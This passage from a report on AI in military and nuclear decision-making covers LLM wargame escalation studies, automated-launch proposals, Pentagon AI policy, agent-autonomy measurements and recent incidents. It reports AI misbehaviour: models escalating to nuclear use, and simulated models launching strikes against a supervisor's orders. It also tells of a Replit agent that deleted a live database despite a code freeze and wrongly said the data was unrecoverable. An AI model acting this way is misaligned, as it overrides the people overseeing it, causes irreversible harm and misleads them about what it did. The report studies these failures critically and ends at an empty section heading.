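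They ran each version only a few times, and their game had different goals from Payne's and no menu, so they do not know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the training texts are the cause instead. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it.

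Finding the cause of escalation would help developers, but it matters less for decisions about launch authority. A state that put a system in charge of nuclear weapons would almost certainly give it an objective, which would probably include not losing. If goals like that cause escalation, the deployed model would have the same problem.

### The same model in different tests

Later studies used more models and very different questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied the state and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. About half the scenarios were crises in which a nuclear-armed state could escalate. In these, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

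Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this gap need not be bias, since real nuclear doctrines differ.

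The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore get different advice, one to take a nuclear option and the other a non-nuclear one. Asking several times is an easy way to expose some of this instability, but a consistent model isn't necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in these crises and also chose nuclear use the most often.

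Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a much harsher test. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and launching guaranteed victory. In one version, the country was winning comfortably and did not need to launch. In that version, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time in English, and GPT-5.2 always launched.

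GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the test:

| Test | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Tactical nuclear use or higher in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Tactical nuclear use or higher in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent, opponent unable to retaliate, in English | Nuclear launch in 90 of 90 runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, crises with real states | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

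The rows measure slightly different things, and a model has many chances to escalate in a single game. Someone who had seen only the last row would still have badly mispredicted the others.

### Can better instructions prevent escalation?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because users can easily make them more restrained. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small open model, Mistral 7B. When the prompt told the model to write down ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and the share of games with nuclear actions fell from about six in ten to none. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero cut the escalation score by 48%.

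This result is useful to anyone who uses a model to draft scenarios or options. It is weak support for trusting a model with a launch decision, because seeing no nuclear use in ten games is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about one game in four. Elbaum and Panter also tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, which would matter to a military customer.

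Small changes to a prompt can also make models more likely to use force. In Touchent's experiment, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its reasoning in English, an instruction unrelated to nuclear weapons, raised its rate of unnecessary launches from 40% to 93%. When it was told to reason in Japanese instead, with the same English prompt, the rate was 37%. Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. This may be because protecting American lives ranked higher.

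Training seems to reduce escalation, though the evidence is indirect. Elbaum and Panter note that the model that escalated the most in Rivera and colleagues' study was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. Payne suspects that such training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines. If so, the training made nuclear use less likely but did not rule it out, and the restraint largely disappeared when the model was about to lose.

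Neither instructions nor training can replace limits on what a model is able to do. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and in which better reasoning did not reduce the risk. A model with neither the launch codes nor a connection to the weapons could not launch a strike even if it disobeyed such an order.

### Fiction and human players

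A model may launch a nuclear strike in a game because it treats the scenario as one in which nobody will die. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike but took part when the same decision was a move in a board game, which suggests that the framing matters. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences. The models still escalated, but the countries were named after colours, and nobody knows whether the models treated the scenario as real.

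If models do behave differently in fiction, their choices in games and exercises, whether dangerous or safe, may be poor evidence of how they would act in a real crisis. The same problem arises with any system that recognises when it is being tested. In the 1979 false alarm, people mistook a simulation for a real attack. A model could make the opposite error and mistake a real crisis for an exercise.

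People also escalate in wargames. League and Dawson write that these games push human players towards action in a way that real life does not, so a high rate of nuclear use by models does not show that they are more reckless than people would be in the same game. None of the simulations with a nuclear option described here included human players for comparison. The closest evidence is a 2021 finding by Emery, cited by Rivera and colleagues, that heavily computerised wargames led to nuclear use more often, but those computers were not running language models.

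Panda and Reddie think that games played entirely by models show how models behave but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a good objection to using the games to predict wars between human leaders, but a much weaker one to using them to decide what a model should be allowed to do, because for that we need to know how the model behaves.

### What the simulations imply for launch authority

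None of these percentages can be used as the error rate p in the expected-loss formula, because a deployed system would face a different mix of situations. The researchers chose many of their scenarios because they were difficult or extreme. A deployed system would also have different instructions and data, and probably a newer model.

The case for withholding launch authority does not depend on a precise error rate, however, because anyone who wants to hand over that authority needs evidence that the system will behave well in a crisis nobody has foreseen. So far, changing the deadline, the goal or the language of reasoning has been enough to change a model's choice, and researchers discovered these effects only by trying the changes. This matters less for a system that drafts exercise scenarios, because an editor can correct the drafts.

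"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but added that models already advise human strategists. Advice is the more immediate concern. The instability that Jensen and colleagues found is a good reason not to ask a model for a single recommendation during a crisis. Planners with weeks to spare could ask it for a range of options, reword and repeat the question, and have experts examine the results.

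The LessWrong post suggests giving AI a veto that could stop a human escalation but never start one. This could prevent some terrible mistakes. But the same unpredictability could make the system block a valid order, and a state that relies on always being able to retaliate is unlikely to accept that risk. A safer version would let the AI raise an objection that people could overrule, provided they had time to read it.

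## Surveys and policy disputes over the cost of restrictions

Keeping AI systems away from dangerous actions can make an organisation less capable, because an unrestricted system may be able to do things that a restricted one cannot. It can also slow the organisation down, because people need time to check and approve actions. If the AI's supplier sets the limits, the organisation depends on that company's judgment. Military planners and officials have complained about all three effects.

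### Threats that nobody can call off

A state that keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons may find it harder to make some threats credible. Using nuclear weapons against another nuclear-armed state invites destruction in return, so the other side may reasonably doubt that a leader would follow through. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent a crash.

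Leaders have other ways to commit themselves to a threat, such as making it publicly, so that backing down would embarrass them, or giving launch authority to junior officers. In each case somebody still has to decide to launch, and may refuse. A computer does not account for the consequences of a launch unless someone has programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore predicted that automating the launch would make a threat more believable and the target more willing to give in.

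They tested this in three British experiments, registering their predictions beforehand so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In the human-controlled version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the automated version, an AI system would launch if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed that the AI system was on.

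The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. Its automated version stated that a computer would make the final decision. The second, in February 2024, dropped that sentence and had about 1,060 participants. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read the second experiment's wording. Each MP saw both nuclear threats, while each member of the public saw only one.

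Making the nuclear threat explicit had a large effect on the public, even without automation. In the first experiment, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The table shows the additional effect of automation over an explicit threat alone.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
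|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing Russia's line | Down | No clear change | Down about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Up | No clear change (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy, and they only partly fit the theory. Automation made MPs less willing to cross the line but not noticeably more likely to expect a launch, which in the theory is the reason for backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when facing an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

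The effect on the 117 MPs was also modest, at nine percentage points, or about ten MPs. On the seven-point scale that measured opposition to crossing the line, an explicit threat that left Putin in control had about 70% of the effect of the automated one. A leader who wants to frighten an opponent can therefore get most of the benefit from an explicit threat, without giving a computer any authority.

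Even this small advantage appeared under favourable conditions. Putin had announced the system publicly, and the target's own intelligence agencies had confirmed that it was on. In a real crisis the target would probably doubt both the machine and the announcement. Explicit threats of either kind also raised British public support for military spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament, which a state making such threats would not want. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are no reason to build an automated launch system.

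The threat is credible because nobody can stop the launch once NATO crosses the line, but this also means nobody can stop it if a sensor wrongly reports that NATO has done so. The trigger in the experiment is also much easier to set off by accident than Perimeter's, which required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A war over Estonia would involve large numbers of aircraft and missiles. If the system classified 1,000 objects a day and mistook one in 100,000 for a NATO attack, it would start a nuclear war after 100 days on average.

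An override would reduce this risk, but an opponent who knew about it would have less reason to believe the threat. A state could preserve the threat by keeping the override secret, or by only pretending to have the system, as long as opponents believed the bluff. The experiments measured the effect of believing that an automated system exists, so they do not show that a state has to build one to get the benefit.

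### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

The best-known case for automating American retaliation, Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), argued mainly that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to decide. A submarine-launched missile arrives in about 15 minutes, but a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might take six. Other cruise missiles fly low and can evade radar. If an enemy believed it could destroy American command before anyone gave an order to retaliate, deterrence would fail.

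They considered three other solutions. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike and then respond, strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or place its own fast missiles near its rivals to push them into arms control. Each had serious drawbacks. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. They admitted that AI had many failures and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it can with the board game Go. They said their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever solution the country chose.

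*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) described the system in more detail. Soon after taking office, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president the already chosen response that best fitted the attack. In a crisis, the president could switch on automatic mode and announce this to the enemy, and the system would then carry out that response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before a warning was passed on, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

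The peacetime planning sessions are a good idea. Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president in a real attack would be making the decision for the first time. But a president can rehearse without an AI system, so the value of these sessions is not a reason to automate launches.

The automatic mode is much harder to defend. Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch some errors, but in the experiments with independently written programs, different designs often failed on the same unusual cases. Matching an attack to the nearest prepared scenario also works worst when nobody imagined that attack or false alarm. If all the algorithms agreed on a false warning, the system would not call for human help.

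### Ways to give the president more time

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputed the claim that warning time was disappearing. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched on a missile, is hard to track but slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long route, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens coastal cities but cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real problem, but have been for decades. O'Brien also doubted that an automated system could cope with an enemy feeding it false data and destroying its sensors.

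His cheaper remedies included mobile command posts, backup communications and in-flight refueling for the president's plane. Submarines could also carry a sealed letter of last resort, with instructions to follow if the government is gone. These measures serve the same purpose as the automated system by helping leaders, or their instructions, survive long enough to have an effect.

Speed matters less if enough weapons will survive the attack. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations in which hundreds of American missiles in silos would probably survive a Russian first strike, and submarines at sea are even harder to destroy. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) argues for giving up launch on warning and building a command system that could survive an attack and then order retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin objected that absorbing a first strike means accepting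 the deaths of many Americans. Launching sooner might destroy weapons that the attacker had held back, but it would not stop the missiles already on their way.

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), an admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposes letting the president order a response that would begin a few hours later. He points out that a president facing an uncertain warning can make the terrible mistake of ignoring a real attack or of responding to a false one with missiles that nobody can recall. Under his plan, if the warning proved false, the command system would still be intact and the president could cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry it out.

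A mistaken war would then require a false warning, a launch order, and the loss of either the president or the whole command system before anyone could cancel the order. Winnefeld thinks this combination is extremely unlikely. It is more likely if the failures have a common cause, and Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might fake a warning on several systems and then cut communications. But the attacker would have to keep communications cut for hours without a nuclear explosion having damaged them. Compared with automatic launching, the delay weakens deterrence very little and leaves much more time to discover a mistake.

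Advances in AI could weaken this case. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that if an enemy could use AI to find submarines reliably, a state might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate. It would then have a stronger reason to launch quickly. Protecting the submarines would still be better than giving software launch authority, because deciding faster does not prevent false warnings.

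Some opponents of legal limits still see them as a disadvantage. 19FortyFive's *The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act is Bad Legislation* objects that a bill requiring meaningful human control would not make nuclear command more efficient or more likely to survive an attack. That may be true, but the bill was meant to write existing policy into law. The Pentagon would mainly lose the freedom to change that policy on its own.

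### "Speed wins"

Outside nuclear command, the argument that caution slows the military's use of AI too much has become official policy. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, declared that "speed wins" and told staff to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". It wanted new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. It listed testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that could waive any requirement not written into law.

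The Navy's July 2026 strategy makes the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy's main measure is the average time between capturing new data and acting on it. It also creates an "AI War Council" that can approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. The strategies described in the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* also follow the January memo.

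The argument behind this is sensible, because an army that spends two years approving a tool goes without it for two years, and an enemy that adopts a similar tool sooner also learns sooner how to use it. In the net-value formula, each month of delay loses the value of every action the system would have performed correctly. For tasks where errors are easy to fix, such as summarising reports or scheduling repairs, that loss can easily exceed the harm from an imperfect model.

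The memo mistakenly applies one rule to tasks with very different stakes. Its projects range from office work to an "Agent Network" of AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which means finding and striking targets. The formula gives opposite results for office work and for kill chain execution. The memo does not mention nuclear weapons, but a culture that treats testing as an obstacle could affect the systems around them.

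Frequent updates also make testing less useful. Strictly speaking, the 300 or so error-free trials needed to show an error rate below 1% apply only to the model tested. If a new model arrives every month, testers need to run about ten trials a day, which is easy for document summaries. Showing an error rate below one in a million would take about 100,000 trials a day, each with a realistic case and a reliable answer.

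Inkstick criticizes the strategy for measuring success by how fast the department adopts technology rather than how well the technology works. This is slightly unfair, since the memo also calls for measuring the effect on missions. But the memo requires monthly reports on deployment speed and no equivalent report on errors, so managers have a clearer incentive to deploy quickly than to avoid mistakes.

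People can often check an AI's work and still keep most of the time it saves. The Decoder reports that a Navy program cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. If officers then spent eight hours checking the plan, the task would still take only about 5% of the original time. Skipping the check would save one more working day, which is rarely worth the risk in submarine planning.

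Checking is a greater burden in combat. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites an American official's account of the campaign in Iran, in which forces using an AI-supported targeting system dealt with 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 342 a day. Reviewing each for an hour would require roughly 43 officers working eight-hour shifts. A large military can provide that many reviewers for fixed targets such as buildings. But more reviewers would not help with a missile launcher that drives away after ten minutes, so a requirement to check would let some targets escape.

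### Anthropic's two exceptions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was about who may set limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the American government's classified networks. Pentagon officials say the company first asked for 25 pages of restrictions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Months of argument reduced these to two: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that the restrictions were in both the contract and the models' built-in safeguards.

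The January memo required officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises what followed, using a later court opinion. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth declared the company's products a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered their removal within 180 days.

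Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. He said publicly that current AI is "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and DW reported him as saying that mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values". Anthropic maintained that it had never sought a say in particular operations, which it considered the military's decision, and that its exceptions covered only broad kinds of use.

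Hegseth replied that the arms maker Raytheon does not tell the government how to use its missiles. Speakers at a debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* argued similarly that the United States already has a chain of command under civilian control, and that limits set by contractors could give technology executives a veto over it. This objection is strong when the disagreement is about values, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. It is weaker when the disagreement is about reliability. A missile maker that knows its product fails in certain conditions should say so, and the buyer would be unwise to punish it for the warning.

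On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The vote was 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the department had ample grounds for treating Claude's presence in its systems as a national-security risk.

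On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a federal court's decision in California on a parallel designation. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

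The ban deprived the military of some capability. In April or May, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The National Security Agency kept using it on an "experimental" basis, and one recently departed official told reporters that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". In July, the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September, then within a month told them to wait. Pentagon officials say that other companies' models have replaced Claude on nearly all the military systems that used it. This suggests that the two restrictions had deprived the department of little that it could not buy elsewhere.

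### Depending on a supplier's judgment

A supplier's limits create a risk that the military's own limits do not. An officer can ask a commander to change a standing order, but a model with built-in safeguards may refuse a legitimate task during an operation, when nobody on hand can correct it. The supplier might also change or withdraw the model for reasons unrelated to safety. A military that relies on one company for an essential job faces these risks even if the company's judgment is good.

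The government has responded by buying AI from several companies and reducing their control over it. By May, eight companies had agreed to provide AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Fudan University. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) reports that a White House memo in June forbade companies from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system in government use without federal approval. Having several suppliers is good practice whatever one thinks of Anthropic's restrictions. The ban on modifications is more awkward, because a company that discovers a dangerous fault would need permission to fix it.

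Google's reported contract shows how weak a negotiated restriction can be. It says the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. When the AI runs on a classified network, Google may never learn whether the military has followed these terms, and it could do little about a violation it discovered.

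Supplier limits have one advantage over limits that a military sets for itself, which a commander can simply lift. Torges noted that safeguards of this kind usually need the commander's consent, and here the Pentagon withheld it. A law could restrain commanders just as firmly without giving a private company the final say, and it would bind every supplier equally. On autonomous weapons, the June memo instead gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's own directive.

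## What deployed AI systems are allowed to do, and where limits failed

Besides arguing with the Pentagon about what an AI system should be allowed to do, Anthropic has measured what its customers' agents actually do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that agents running on Anthropic's models made through its public service for developers. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code, looking up a record or sending a message. One of Anthropic's Claude models then read each call in context and judged how risky it was, whether anyone was supervising it and whether people could undo it.

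About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop "in some way" for 73%, a looser standard than requiring a person to approve the action. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

That 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so that an agent answering customers takes one with every reply and many coding agents never do. If they were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. Most are likely harmless, since emails rarely cause serious harm. Checking irreversible actions would probably not take much work either, because a person who approved only those would review about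 eight calls in every thousand.

The supervision figures are less certain. When Anthropic's researchers checked the model's labels by hand, its "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled an action as supervised when it was not, for example when the agent was only moderating a message that a person had written. The true share of supervised actions is therefore probably below 73%. However, some customers may have staff who review the results later, and Anthropic cannot see those reviews.

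A safeguard can also be in place but work poorly. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action still let through roughly 40% of the unwanted ones.

### Less supervision on harder jobs

Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Either way, people supervise complex tasks less closely, even though mistakes in them are probably harder to spot.

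Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, provides better evidence on experience because Anthropic can follow whole sessions. By default, the user has to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

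Anthropic thinks that experienced users are moving from approving individual actions to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, and watching is probably a sensible way to supervise code. But the interruption rate is weak evidence of vigilance. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help. Nobody counted the errors for which users should have interrupted the agent but didn't.

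Interrupting also works only if someone is paying attention. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who checks after 45 minutes can stop the agent's next action but may be unable to undo the earlier ones.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. This is useful, but an agent can only ask about a problem it recognises. Asking also can't replace limits on an agent's actions when those limits exist because nobody fully trusts its judgment.

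Anthropic concludes that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but laboratory evidence on people who approve actions all day also supports it. The conclusion is sound for actions that people can undo, but a high-consequence action has to be checked beforehand because stepping in later would not help.

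The volume of work is growing too. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic found that users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool. Few people could read and approve every action carefully for that long.

### Why software came first

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the February study, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers were the first to use agents at scale, and their work is unusually easy to supervise. They can run the code, compare it with the previous version and review it before releasing it. Anthropic says that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, and sometimes the same expertise as doing the work.

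The reassuring averages therefore come largely from the field where oversight is easiest. They could get worse as agents spread to other fields, even if nobody relaxes the rules.

Averages also say little about the most dangerous uses. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. These are some of the groups with the highest risk or autonomy:

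| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium metal and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

Many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and Anthropic cannot tell whether the trades were real. For privacy, its software also dropped any group with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use by a handful of customers would not appear in the results. The study therefore cannot show that high-consequence actions are absent.

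The study covers one company's models, and one of those models assigned the labels. Judging calls one at a time misses harm that arises from a combination. Reading a customer list and sending a message are each harmless, but an agent that reads the list and then sends a message may have leaked it. Because the researchers sampled calls rather than jobs, long jobs with many small steps, such as editing code, count for more than short ones.

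### A live database during a code freeze

In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an American technology investor who was using the agent to build an application. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on any changes, and by his public account had repeatedly told the agent about it. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data, but he tried and succeeded.

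The code freeze was only an instruction. The agent still had permission to change the live database, so the freeze depended on the agent obeying it. If Lemkin's agent had been able to write only to a test copy, with a person moving finished changes to the live version, the same mistake would have done very little damage. Replit's chief executive apologised and said that the company would start separating test databases from live ones automatically.

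Software engineers have long used this separation, which adds a few minutes to each release. NORAD adopted it only after its 1979 false alarm. A group of agents in Anthropic's sample released fixes to live applications, which suggests that some customers consider the time saved worth the risk. They may be right if the application is small and has good backups, but they should check the backups themselves, since the agent was wrong about backups too.

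### The Chinese ship

Taking away permissions would not have prevented a more serious failure in the spring of 2026, because the AI system had no power to act. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that American forces in the Middle East had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship during the war with Iran, after an intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The four people who described the episode to CNN said the report was wrong.

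*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong, though Keating points out that CNN's account leaves open exactly how the analyst reached the conclusion. The analyst had AI write up the result as a standard intelligence report, which then spread through the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

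| Stage | What could have caught the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst checks the answer against the manifest and intercepts | The analyst accepted the answer |
| AI formats the findings | A note that a chatbot had identified the cargo | The report looked like any other |
| The report circulates | A reader asks what the claim is based on | Commanders treated it as accurate |
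| Forces prepare to board | Officials examine the original intelligence | They found the error and stopped |

The second use of AI, turning notes into a standard format, may have done as much damage as the first, even though the task seems ideal for an AI system because anyone can compare the result with the notes. Experienced readers use a document's form to judge how much work went into it. Here the form misled them, and they had no obvious reason to treat the central claim as a chatbot's guess.

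The commanders who read the ship report all relied on one analyst, who depended on one chatbot, so having many readers did not provide many independent checks. The four command centres in the 1979 false alarm also relied on a single source.

Some retellings are wrong about who caught the mistake. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovers that the report came from AI. CNN reported that the analyst wrote the report and other officials investigated it, according to the long excerpt in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The difference matters because the people who caught the mistake had not produced the report and went back to the evidence.

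They also had time, because a cargo ship is slow and a boarding can wait a day if someone has doubts. But the check came only after aircraft had taken off. After the 1980 alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare data before alerting crews. A similar rule, requiring someone to examine the original intelligence before forces move, would have taken perhaps an hour or two to follow and spared the military most of this episode.

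Human analysts also make such mistakes without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming expert at Stanford and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who never question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its basis. If so, the most useful rule would govern what analysts ask AI to do. A chatbot could find and translate the relevant lines of a manifest, with a link to each one, so that the analyst could check them in minutes and decide what the cargo was.

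It is hard to say how close the episode came to disaster. One of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war", while The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes a serious diplomatic incident as the likely result of a boarding. A diplomatic incident seems the safer guess, since states usually protest about a boarded merchant ship before they shoot. Even so, a misread cargo list is a very bad reason to risk an armed confrontation between two nuclear powers.

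The story rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. According to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, it also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Its sources said that similar errors had happened before, and that different military organisations use different tools, with no common standard for checking AI output. Nobody can therefore estimate how often such reports are wrong, or how many errors go unnoticed because no aircraft are launched in response.

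### What targeting software does

The American military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes its three core functions as generating possible targets, matching them with weapons, and assessing the damage after a strike. To find targets, Maven compares public information with classified sources such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases.

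People are supposed to check the results at several points. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of buildings, such as schools, that forces must not strike. Specialists match weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and others use the plan to write orders for individual units. Pentagon policy requires that humans select every target. Maven speeds up some of these stages. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, has said that AI can do hours or days of his planners' work in seconds.

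Accounts of Claude's part differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. According to Defense One, Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps the operator work with Maven's other components, many of which predate language models. The accounts may differ partly because Claude is being confused with the whole system. Neither account shows that Claude proposed as a target the school that American missiles are believed to have hit on that first day.

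### The strike on the school in Minab

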